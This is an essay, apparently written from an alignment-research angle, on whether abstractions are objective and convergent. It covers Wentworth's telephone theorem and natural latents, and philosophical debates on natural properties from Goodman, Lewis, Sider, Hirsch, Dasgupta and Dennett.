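The amount of information about M₁ can only fall along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough along, each step therefore passes on nearly all the information that remains. In the party game, the original words usually disappear, but the rough length of the message may survive.

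The surviving information has to sit in some function of each layer whose value hardly changes from one layer to the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

For a sealed box of gas, the layers can be the complete states of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions soon scramble the molecules' positions and velocities, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. These three determine the temperature, density and pressure, which physicists already use to describe gases. On Wentworth's account, those variables are the natural ones because nothing else about the gas helps predict its distant future.

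The match between layers needs to be exact only in the limit, which Wentworth illustrated with string. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, and these errors accumulate, so individual pieces drift away from the original length. But generation n contains 2ⁿ pieces, and their average differs from the previous generation's average by only about σ/√2ⁿ. The squares of these differences add up to σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = σ², so however many generations are cut, the average remains as good a guide to the original length as one freshly cut copy.

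### What the telephone theorem leaves open

Leon Lang, one of the three reviewers behind *Natural Abstractions*, commented under Wentworth's post that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological" to him, though he found the proof interesting. The function f in the proof is the conditional distribution P(M₁ | Mₙ), which is everything one could reasonably believe about the start of the chain after seeing layer n. Predicting M₁ from that layer requires nothing more, and those beliefs can't keep getting vaguer forever. Energy and volume are enough for a gas, but the proof doesn't show how to find such quantities in other systems.

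Lang also noticed that the theorem's summary of each layer contains only what one needs to predict a single target, M₁. Someone who wanted to predict many distant things at once might have to keep far more information.

The theorem also does not imply that the summary is small. If every layer copies the entire previous layer, all the information survives and the summary is as big as the system. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth called it "basically proven" that a much lower-dimensional summary is enough for most physical systems, but acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. The 2023 reviewers objected that the claim was precisely about dimension.

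The evidence for small summaries comes from actual systems. The slides for Wentworth's Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how much correlation runs through each independent channel. They start at 598,000 and drop to 121, then to 0.19 and 0.001, so a single number carries nearly all the correlation. The summary slide adds that one can *pick* the chunks of the world so that the summaries are small, which is a weaker claim than that they are small for any chunks.

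The theorem doesn't establish discreteness either, because it treats the summary as one undivided whole. It also concerns the limit of infinite distance, while most abstractions people care about matter at much shorter distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the jiggling of the gear's atoms. Taken literally, the theorem would put the speed and the jiggling in the same category. To recover the speed, one would have to find a stretch of the chain where the amount of information stays nearly constant before falling again, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such stretches exist.

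### Redundant information

Another difficulty is that the summary depends on how one draws the layers. Wentworth's 2022 definition removes this dependence by starting from redundant information, which survives the loss of any single part.

Redundant information can be defined exactly for a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a probability distribution over their values. A resampling procedure picks a part at random, erases its value, and draws a new value from the distribution of that part given all the others. It repeats this many times. The redundant information is whatever one can still infer about the starting values from the final ones.

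Wentworth's first example is a collection of human genomes. At most positions everyone has the same letter, so a redrawn genome will have it too. If a tenth of people carry a mutation, the redrawn genome has about a 10% chance of carrying it. Redrawing preserves the common human sequence, though individual peculiarities soon disappear.

The definition is strict, as the example of a coin and a written record of how it landed shows. The two are erased in turn, and each is redrawn from the other. If the record is always right, this can go on forever without losing the original result. But if the record is wrong one time in ten, each redrawing multiplies the correlation with the original record by 0.8, and only about 1% of it is left after twenty redrawings.

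The definition only works for systems with infinitely many parts, because in any finite system where no combination of values is strictly impossible, redrawing eventually destroys all information about the original values. Suppose the system is a stick together with n measurements of its length, each with an independent error of σ. The length drifts a little in every round, and over T rounds it wanders by about σ√(2T/n). Ten thousand rounds move it by 0.14σ if there are a million measurements, which leaves the original length recognisable, but by 14σ if there are only a hundred. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether n or T goes to infinity first. Wentworth acknowledged the problem and hoped that a mathematician would resolve it.

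In return, the definition should give a single summary for all distances. Information that passes through many layers must be readable from each of them, so erasing one layer can't destroy it. Whatever survives distance should therefore also survive redrawing, however one chooses the layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner found this plausible, but they had only a sketch of a proof and weren't sure it could be completed. They also pointed out that information present in just two places counts as redundant, as with the coin and its record. To find information that is present nearly everywhere, one would have to choose how many parts to erase at once, and the number would have to be large.

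### Natural latents

Later work uses a definition that makes sense for as few as two parts. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain what people observe, without its being among the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over the parts X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

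Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Redundancy means that each part alone nearly determines Λ. In the redundancy condition, H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, and ε is a small tolerance. Mediation can have a tolerance too. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk and, once the temperature is known, the motions of the particles in one chunk are independent of those in the other.

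Each condition is trivial to satisfy without the other. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, but it contains a lot of detail that has nothing to do with X₂. A constant is perfectly redundant but contains no information. A Λ that satisfies both conditions must contain everything the two parts have in common, because of mediation, and nothing else, because of redundancy.

This also makes a natural latent unique. Suppose that Λ and Λ′ are both natural over the same parts. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′, so Λ′ is information the parts share, and Λ contains all the information they share. Λ therefore determines Λ′. By the same argument, Λ′ determines Λ, so the two variables contain the same information under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If the conditions hold only approximately, the two variables match only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell use this result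 to relate the concepts of two agents, but the uniqueness is a fact about a probability distribution and involves no agents.

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value. According to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, one can construct a latent that is never much worse than the best available, so if the constructed one is poor, no good one exists. One can therefore calculate whether a system has a natural latent.

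### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and splits the results into two batches of 1,000. The bias is the probability p of heads. For anyone who knew p, the first batch would be no help in predicting the second, so p satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also gives a good estimate of p. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/1000)

which is about 0.016 when p is near 0.5. If the first batch contains 620 heads, the second will very probably contain between 560 and 680. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two batches.

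If there are only three flips and each is treated as a separate part, no such latent exists. Any candidate would have to be readable from a single flip, so it could contain no more than that flip's result, which the other two don't reveal. A latent containing no information wouldn't work either, because flips of a coin with unknown bias are not independent.

Even for batches of 1,000, the approximation isn't as tight as it first looks, because p has infinitely many decimal places and a batch can't determine them beyond the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate what happens if p is replaced with something coarser, the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the median of the other. But the median fails mediation, because someone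 who knows only that heads came up more often in both batches would still learn a great deal about the second by hearing that the first had 900 heads. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for roughly one of them.

Earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that leaving out any one part makes little difference to what one knows about Λ. For example, one can learn nearly as much about a die's bias from 999 rolls as from 1,000. p meets this standard better than the stronger one, but still not perfectly. Adding the second batch of flips to the first reduces the standard error from 0.016 to 0.011, a gain of half a bit, and the gain stays at half a bit for larger batches. The information the batches share grows to about 8.9 bits for batches of a million, so the half-bit error becomes relatively small, but even in this textbook case p is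 a natural latent only to a degree.

### Which parts

The same flips had a natural latent when grouped in batches but not when taken one at a time. Chan, Lang and Jenner give a more troubling example, in which two descriptions of a system contain the same information but only one has any redundancy.

They imagine two particles on a line that are either both to the right of zero or both to the left. For example, a coin toss could place both particles near +10 metres or both near −10, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one metre. Either particle's position, x₁ or x₂, reveals the side, and given the side, the positions are independent. The side is therefore a natural latent, and it carries one bit of information.

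Physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and its separation instead. If the masses are equal, these are

c = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = x₂ − x₁

The centre c reveals the side, but d doesn't, because the 10 metres cancel out in the subtraction. The sum and difference of two independent normal errors of equal size are themselves independent, so c and d share no information. With no redundancy left, the natural latent is empty. Yet the particles haven't changed, and anyone can calculate the positions from c and d, or c and d from the positions. Cruder changes of variables also alter how much information is redundant. Listing every variable twice makes all the information redundant, and merging all the variables into one leaves no redundancy.

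A chair has the same problem as the example with two particles, so the problem isn't limited to small systems, for which Wentworth told the reviewers he doesn't expect a satisfactory definition of redundancy. The position of any piece of a chair shows roughly where the chair is, so its location is highly redundant. But if one lists the position of the chair's centre and then how far each piece lies from it, the location appears only once, however many pieces there are.

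A better reply is that physics favours some descriptions. Forces depend on where things are, and influences spread through space from each place to the next, so regions of space and time are not an arbitrary choice of parts. Nobody can measure a chair's centre of mass at a single spot without knowing how the rest of the chair is arranged. This seems right to me for ordinary objects, but the definitions don't include it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two agents can agree on some way to divide up what they observe. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it "extremely speculative" that most practical cases have one right choice of variables, and knew of no good theory for finding it.

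It also helps that different ways of dividing a system into parts often give the same answer. A tank of gas has the same temperature whether one divides it into two halves or a thousand cubes. But the parts can't be too small, because a single molecule reveals very little about the temperature. This is a serious restriction for everyday concepts. A carbon atom from a dog is no different from a carbon atom from a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms, although it is redundant over pieces large enough to contain the animal's DNA. Wentworth accepts that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday abstractions. He has considered requiring only that one can recognise the dog from most random samples of, say, 2% of its atoms. The simplest version of this fails, because one can encode a message so that it can be recovered from any 2% of the variables but no single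 variable reveals anything about it.

### Whose probabilities

Both conditions also refer to a probability distribution P, and the natural latent can change with it. If a trustworthy expert has certified that the coin is fair, the two batches of flips are independent, so they share no information and the natural latent over them is empty. The bias is a natural latent only for somebody who is uncertain about it. Similarly, the temperature of a gas is not a natural latent over its chunks for someone who already knows the temperature.

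One could try to take the observer out of P by reading it as a frequency, but one would then have to choose a population, which is not much easier than choosing whose beliefs to use. If a factory makes coins with many different biases, it is a fact about the factory's output that two batches of flips from the same coin resemble each other. But the coin also belongs to other populations, such as all the coins from the same machine or all the coins ever made, and the spread of biases is different in each.

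A small difference in P can also greatly change the natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a communication line takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One engineer is almost sure that the output copies the input, and another is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion). The natural latent between input and output is the entire million-bit message for the first engineer and empty for the second. Each latent meets the conditions under its own engineer's distribution to within about a billionth of a bit.

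The engineers' distributions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of difference between distributions. The engineers would agree after checking the first hundred bits of output against the input. So two distributions can be close by this measure even when their natural latents differ by a million bits.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial solution. If each engineer constructs a latent by redrawing values, as in the definition of redundant information, the two latents still differ by about a million bits. But the engineers agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a similar bound for other distributions, although it gets worse as the number of parts grows. They also considered assuming a single true distribution that every agent tries to learn, which would solve the problem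 by stipulation.

One commenter doubted that the result needed repairing. A short paper with a decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to divide up the brain quite differently, and it probably should. This also fits the engineers, who disagree about something important but happen to be easy to convince. But it means that natural latents depend on what one currently believes, and sometimes a small change in belief is enough to change them.

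### Pressure, volume and temperature

Gases are the usual example of an abstraction that nobody had to choose. In February 2024 another researcher, Martín Soto, asked Wentworth whether gases really show this. Soto suspected that pressure is a useful abstraction only for creatures that care about large-scale patterns, and not for someone who cares about the exact position of one molecule.

Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, volume and temperature are still the right summary of the gas even for someone who wants to predict the later position of that one molecule. The molecule's position is part of the gas's later state, and these three quantities already summarise practically everything in the earlier state that helps to predict the later one.

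Soto replied that pressure and the molecule's position each sort the gas's possible microscopic states into groups, and that the two groupings cut across each other, so knowing the pressure doesn't help locate the molecule. Wentworth answered that people don't get to pick which groupings they track, because their observations determine what they can tell apart and have limited precision. Molecular motion is chaotic, so nobody can predict the molecule's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, unless they begin with extraordinarily precise measurements. People's only choice is whether to discard more information.

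In that case, Soto said, the summary is natural relative to a set S of quantities that the observer can track. An observer with different senses would have a different S, and might have different summaries. Wentworth agreed, and argued that generally capable agents will extend what they can track, for instance by building instruments. That is a claim about agents and needs its own defence. Soto concluded that people have a vague intuition that pressure will always be useful because of some fundamental statistical property of reality, and that this is "not quite true".

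The extent of this relativity depends on how much S can vary, and for the single molecule S can hardly vary. In ordinary air a molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, roughly 200 times its own width, and each collision multiplies any error in its predicted course by about that factor. Ten collisions take less than two nanoseconds and multiply the error by more than 10²⁰. No instrument could measure the starting positions precisely enough to compensate, and quantum mechanics would rule out such precision anyway. The limit is therefore formally one on observers, but it applies to every observer made of matter.

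Other quantities give Soto a stronger case. Neon is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, neon-20 and neon-22, and in a well-mixed tank their proportion is the same everywhere and doesn't change. Someone with a mass spectrometer can measure it in any sample of the gas, but someone with only a thermometer and a pressure gauge may not know there are two isotopes. If the proportion varies from tank to tank, it belongs in the first observer's summary along with pressure and temperature, and the second observer will leave it out. Chaos doesn't remove this difference. Wentworth allowed in 2021 that the list of variables might be extended if someone found something else that the gas conserves. He could answer, as the reply to John Maxwell did, that the complete summary belongs to the gas and each observer gets part of it. That answer works if X stands for the full physical state of the gas, but if X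 stands for what a particular observer can detect, Soto is right that the summary changes with the observer.

### Relative, but not up to anyone

The objectivity that remains is conditional. Once someone has fixed the parts, the probability distribution and the tolerance, whether a given variable satisfies mediation and redundancy is a mathematical question whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Speed is similar. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. There is no single correct speed, but once the reference frame is chosen, the passenger's preferences can't change the figure.

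The same goes for categories that people have created. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters. Anyone can ignore the distinction, but the clusters will remain unless manufacturers build many vehicles that fall in between.

What people want can still influence the choice of parts, since people usually divide up the things that interest them. The conditions are also easy to satisfy for divisions that interest hardly anyone. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies her green lines and adds purple ones of his own. The green lines are an exact natural latent between the two pictures. They are as objective as the temperature of a gas, but they don't matter to anyone who isn't looking at those two pictures.

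There are a great many latents like this. A commenter pointed out that any group of dogs, such as the grey ones with three legs, has common properties beyond those of dogs in general. A thousand dogs can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, and no mind could keep track of a latent for each. Mediation and redundancy determine the best summary for a given set of parts, but not which sets are worth summarising. Some philosophers believe that the world ranks properties, with the most natural ones at the top, but mediation and redundancy don't provide such a ranking.

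## Whether objective structure gives anyone a reason to use it

Even if the world ranked properties from most to least natural, a mind could ignore the ranking, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be a mistake. Their dispute matters for convergence because one candidate for the missing premise about minds is that rational minds think in the terms that fit the world.

### Green and grue

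Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate, *grue*, that poses a problem for this reasoning. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue. By the same reasoning, people should expect emeralds first observed after 3000 to be grue, which means blue.

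The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't, but this obvious objection to "grue" depends on the language one starts with. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and first observed before 3000, or green and not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and first observed before 3000, or bleen and not observed before then", and would find that definition just as contrived.

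More emeralds don't help. Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, R the hypothesis that all are grue, and E the evidence that every emerald observed so far was green. Both hypotheses predict E with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = P(G) / P(R)

Seeing a million green emeralds does not change the ratio, so anyone who favours G afterwards must have favoured it from the start. Subjective Bayesians, a group of probability theorists, conclude that someone who began by favouring R and reasoned correctly is no less rational than those of us who favoured G.

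Goodman's own answer was that people should project "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it to make predictions. On this account, the difference between the two words lies in how people have used them, so a community that had long made predictions with "grue" would be right to continue.

### An elite minority of properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, located the difference in the world instead. He counted any class of things, actual or merely possible, as a property, so being grue and being either golden or wooden are both properties. Any two things share infinitely many such properties and differ in infinitely many others. Properties therefore "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well", and can't explain why two drops of water resemble each other more than either resembles a horse. Lewis singled out a small minority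 of *natural* properties, which account for resemblance and for what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so being metallic might be fairly but not perfectly natural.

Lewis's perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, and there are just enough of them to describe everything without redundancy. Natural latents must meet almost the opposite requirement, since a latent has to be readable from many places. A gear's speed meets that requirement well but would be far down Lewis's ranking. It is fair to ask of either ranking whether anyone has a reason to use the items at the top.

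Lewis used natural properties partly to say what a law of nature is. He took laws to be the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. But how simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. For any system S, however messy, we can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. The single axiom "everything is F" then implies all of S, so any theory could be made as simple as one liked. Lewis prevented this by allowing axioms to mention only perfectly natural properties.

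Lewis also used natural properties to explain how words get their meanings. Hilary Putnam had argued that if only our own theories determine what our words refer to, almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation. "All cows are mammals" is true, for instance, if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" to some set that includes every jelly bean. Lewis replied that reference depends partly on the thing referred to, and that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word means. A person who says "green" in the ordinary way therefore means green and not grue, even if everything they have said so far fits both.

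This eligibility helps settle the meaning of words that a speaker already has, but it gives nobody a new word. It therefore need not lead speakers to the same vocabulary, even though it would apply to all of them. The insect in the gearbox has no term for the gear's speed, so there is no meaning to settle. Even when a speaker has the word, it doesn't always refer to the more natural candidate. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), the philosopher Theodore Sider imagines a community in which everything people call an amulet happens to be gold, apart from one silver ornament. The silver one is plainly an amulet too, although gold is a far more natural category than ornaments thought to ward off evil.

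### Whether true beliefs can be in the wrong terms

Sider also describes a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a flat boundary and blue on the other. Some people divide it along a diagonal line that crosses both colours, and call everything to the left of the line "bred" and everything to the right "rue". They are right about which regions are bred and which are rue, and they have no beliefs about red or blue. Sider holds that they are still doing worse than we would, because their concepts don't match the structure of the world. In his view, using concepts that do match it is an aim of belief in the same way as truth is, and all believers can be judged by that standard whether or not they care about it.

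He regards this value as basic, so he doesn't derive it from another, but he offers some support for it. If the world consists of a set of things E with distinguished relations R among them, then a mind that fully conforms to the world should represent both E and R, and not just get true answers about relations of its own choosing. This is attractive, but someone who doubts that belief aims at R will also doubt that it aims at full conformity in this sense.

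Sider's other considerations appeal to what people value. One is that scientific discoveries seem worth more than equally true statements in scrambled vocabulary. He also imagines a series of worlds that fit our concepts less and less well, from the ordinary physical world, through one that is fundamentally a wave function in a space with very many dimensions, to a computer simulation and finally a lone brain in empty space. He thinks we lose much of what we want from inquiry well before our beliefs become false. Many readers will share this reaction, which is decent evidence that human beings want more than truth, but hardly evidence about minds in general.

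### Speakers of Griculese

A harder case for Sider is a community that has unfamiliar concepts and suffers no obvious loss. Hirsch (1993), in *Dividing reality*, asked why it seems reasonable for words to divide up the world in the ordinary ways, and tested a series of principles that might justify this. *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of the book, describes one of his invented languages. Griculese has no word for green things and none for circular things. It has three others:

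- gricular: green or circular
- grincular: green or not circular
- ngricular: circular or not green

Speakers of this language can still say anything that English speakers can. A thing is green exactly when it is both gricular and grincular, and circular exactly when it is both gricular and ngricular. If their rule is to cross the road when the light is gricular and grincular, they will cross when we do.

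It is difficult to say what these people do wrong. Their vocabulary doesn't give them false beliefs or make them miss any facts, and they needn't make bad predictions. A Griculese speaker who has seen many emeralds can expect the next one to be gricular and grincular, which is to expect a green one. Sider concedes that Hirsch showed how hard it is to support the intuition that we ought to speak in joint-carving terms. He also distinguishes a weaker version of his claim, on which only beliefs with no simple expression in the better vocabulary are defective. By that standard the Griculese speakers do nothing wrong, because "gricular and grincular" expresses the same belief as "green". Sider prefers the stronger version, on which having the wrong concepts is itself a defect.

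Whether a strange language takes more effort to learn and use, as many people first assume, depends on what one uses it for. In Griculese, all three words apply to an object that is both green and circular, and exactly one fails to apply to any other object. A speaker can therefore report both colour and shape by naming the word that fails, if any, which is as brief as an English report. Griculese takes more words when only colour matters. If green fruit is safe to eat whatever its shape, English speakers need one word to identify it and Griculese speakers need two. But if a sorting machine jams on anything that is neither green nor circular, its operator only needs to know whether an object is gricular, which English speakers need both "green" and "circular" to express.

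How hard a category is to learn depends partly on the learner's senses. Human eyes and brains pick out colour and shape separately, so a child would have to learn "gricular" as a combination, and a creature with a different visual system might not. Other difficulties are harder to avoid. A device that detects green things only has to respond to the light they reflect. After the year 3000, a device that detects grue things will also need a record of when somebody first observed each one. Changing the vocabulary would not remove this difference in what the devices must do.

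Agents with limited resources and certain tasks therefore have a real reason to use objective structure, because doing so saves resources. Wentworth's premise that correct and efficient reasoning uses the natural abstractions is a more ambitious claim of the same kind.

### Dasgupta's challenge

Shamik Dasgupta raised a more general problem in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). He argues against anyone who believes in natural properties and thinks they matter to inquiry. Sider (2022) sets out the argument in *Dasgupta's Detonation* to answer it, and it runs roughly as follows.

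1. Believers in natural properties also hold that people ought to theorise in terms of them. Otherwise it is unclear why the distinction deserves attention.
2. They hold that this value is objective, and does not come from human interests, biology or history.
3. Naturalness is a purely metaphysical status, so something must explain why it has this value.
4. For any explanation they offer, one can construct a parallel that favours properties like grue.
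5. No explanation therefore secures the objectivity that they need.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. We can call grue, bleen and their relatives the *shmatural* properties. If a believer says that reference by nature favours natural properties, Dasgupta can define "shmeference", which by nature favours shmatural ones. If the believer says that what we *should* aim for is by definition a set of laws about natural properties, Dasgupta can define what we *shmould* aim for as a set of regularities about shmatural ones. Dasgupta writes that "relations are cheap", and the believer has to explain what is so special about reference and "should" compared with shmeference and "shmould".

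Dasgupta compares his demand with a joke of Lewis's. David Armstrong had explained laws of nature by a relation he called "necessitation". Lewis objected that the name couldn't make the relation necessitate anything, any more than being called Armstrong could give a person mighty biceps. Similarly, calling a property "natural" doesn't make it worth thinking about.

Dasgupta directly attacks only the supposed value of natural properties, not their existence. He then suggests returning to something like Goodman's view, with the world as "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations". A person could stop short of that conclusion and accept that the world has an elite set of properties but that nobody is obliged to use them. That position is very close to accepting an objective set of abstractions without convergence.

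### Replies, and whom they reach

A blunt reply is that Dasgupta has changed the subject, because the question was what scientists should aim for, not what they shmould aim for. Sider thinks that every defender must eventually say something like this, but that it is too early to say it here. He compares the reply with P. F. Strawson's claim that induction is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. A community that expects the opposite of whatever has happened before could say the same about its own word, so a definition alone doesn't make the standard objective.

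Sider therefore offers an account of objectivity. Suppose linguists discover that "martini" applies to any alcoholic drink in a V-shaped glass. A drink made with apple liqueur is then a martini, but this is hardly objective, because people could just as well have used the word more strictly. Now suppose that Mars contains a single atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, yet it is still an objective matter that Mars contains lithium. Sider explains this by saying that lithium-minus is a far less natural property than lithium. On his account, a claim fails to be objective only if some other meaning would change its truth value, would serve the same purpose in the language, and is at least as natural. If the correct account of "ought" mentions natural properties, then Dasgupta's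 substitute is much less natural, and "scientists ought to aim for laws" remains objective.

This defence relies on naturalness to justify the value of naturalness. Sider accepts that it may not persuade Dasgupta or even an undecided reader, because he only wants a position from which people who already value naturalness can reasonably resist the argument. That is a fair aim in metaphysics, but it limits how much the reply can support convergence. If Sider is right, everyone who forms beliefs ought to use joint-carving concepts, including those who don't want to. But an agent that is indifferent to naturalness can be indifferent to this obligation too, and will go on thinking as before.

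*Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) defends the idea that some values need no explanation, and argues that Dasgupta's side faces a similar challenge. Goodman's answer shows why this is plausible. One can ask why the past use of a word should give anybody a reason to rely on it, and define a parallel notion that favours unused words. The paper's reply may rescue the claim that the value of joint-carving is basic, but that claim still applies to everyone while motivating only those who already have the aim.

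Induction seems to offer a more practical reason. Sider suggests that the right starting probabilities are those with the features that explain human survival, and that one such feature is a tendency to project properties like blue rather than properties like grue. A creature that expected food, predators and weather to change in grue-like ways would have died out if the changes were due in its lifetime. But if the date is set at 3000, people who projected grue would have made the same predictions about everything up to now as people who projected green. Survival so far favours green only if we already prefer explanations in natural terms, as Sider thinks we should. The two groups' predictions about emeralds differ only from 3000, when those who project grue will be wrong if emeralds stay green, as most of us expect.

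The inductive reply gives a reason to any agent that has to predict new cases from old ones in a world whose regularities involve fairly natural properties, and there are many such agents. But it is only a reason to expect green emeralds, and an agent can do that without having a word for green. The reply therefore gives Hirsch's speakers no reason to change their language.

A list of natural properties also does not determine what to expect. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread our confidence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube's side is under 1 centimetre is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible areas of a face, the probability is 1/4. Length and area are both plausible candidates for natural properties. Sider, who takes this kind of example from Bas van Fraassen, grants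 that choosing the right language is only the beginning of a solution.

Explanation might need natural properties even if prediction doesn't, as Lewis's account of laws suggests. M. Eddon and Christopher Meacham dispute this in *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015). They examine versions of Lewis's account that don't rely on perfectly natural properties, and propose modifying his other accounts in the same way. If they succeed, even an agent that wants explanations has less reason to look for perfectly natural properties.

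### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between Goodman's and Lewis's. He holds that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if no one has found that description.

His illustration is a set of pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every picture started as the same row of alternating black and white blocks, with a different amount of random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped a fraction p of them, one can instead describe the blocks briefly and then list the exceptions, which takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

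H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is about 73 bits with 1% noise, 422 with 10%, and 730 with 25%. At 50% there is no saving and no pattern, regardless of whether anyone wants to see one.

More than one description may save space. One observer can use a simple pattern and put up with many exceptions, while another uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both can predict further data well enough to profit, and Dennett saw no need for a deeper fact that makes one of the two patterns the real one. He also thought that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, which would have been there all along. (John Dupré defends a similar pluralism about the ways of classifying living things.)

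On this view, an agent that needs to predict the data and has limited memory has a practical reason to use a shorter description, which is a modest answer to Dasgupta's question. Longer descriptions won't fit in its memory, even if someone defines a parallel to compression that favours them. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that has no use for the data or has room to store them all.

Goodman's puzzle returns, however, because the length of a description depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the data x satisfy

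|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between them, so an odd language can't hide a large pattern in a large body of data. With little data, c may exceed the whole saving. And "all green" and "all grue" compress the record of emeralds so far equally well, apart from the cost of translation, so compression alone doesn't tell anyone which to project.

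Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a stricter test. On this test, a physical system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program is enough to interpret the system as having it. This would exclude patterns whose complexity comes mostly from the interpreter, but agents would still be free to ignore the patterns that pass.

Dennett's other main example, the Game of Life, shows how much the practical reason can vary. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A "glider" is a five-cell shape that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps, a person can count 100 cells along the diagonal, as long as nothing is in the glider's way. Applying the rule to every cell of a grid a thousand cells square would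 take 400 million updates, but would give the right answer even if there were a collision. Someone working with pencil and paper therefore has an overwhelming reason to think in gliders, while a fast computer can do the updates in about a second without any concept of a glider.

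## Agents with no use for an abstraction

Limited memory gives an agent a reason to use short descriptions, but what they have to cover depends on what the agent wants. Someone who only counts how many cells in the Game of Life are switched on doesn't need to know where a glider is heading, because a glider has five live cells wherever it goes. The glider is still a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even though this person has no use for it.

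Agents with different goals usually also differ in their senses, memory or surroundings, so it is hard to tell how much their goals affect which abstractions they use. *Abstractions are not Natural* therefore describes two imaginary systems that differ only in how they score points.

### Two scoring rules on one board

The systems play on a six-by-six board of black and white cells. Each system sees all 36 cells at once, can move a cursor one cell at a time, and can flip the colour of the cell under the cursor. After a million steps the game adds up the points, gives the cells random colours and starts again. System A gets a point for each black cell in the top half of the board and each white cell in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each black cell in the inner four-by-four square and each white cell on the rim. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction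 for every cell.

System A can get a perfect score by sweeping the board and flipping any white cell in the top half and any black cell in the bottom half. Its program has to distinguish the two halves. System B can sweep the board in the same way, but its program has to distinguish the inner square from the rim. The essay suggests that each system would probably end up with only the pair of regions it needs. This is likely, because a program under pressure to be short would leave out a distinction that never affects its moves.

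One can calculate how much the two pairs of regions have in common by counting cells.

| | Inner square | Rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top half** | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| **Bottom half** | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| **Whole board** | 16 | 20 | 36 |

For a cell picked at random,

P(inner | top) = 8/18 = 4/9 = 16/36 = P(inner)

Learning that the cell is in the top half therefore doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim, and the mutual information between the two divisions is exactly zero. Likewise, a board that is perfect for system A earns 18 out of 36 points under system B's rule, the same as a random board earns on average.

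The two systems still share some abstractions. Both need to represent a cell, its colour and the position of the cursor, because nobody can play under either rule without them. This supports convergence only weakly, since cells and colours are the finest level of detail in this small world and the systems summarise that detail differently.

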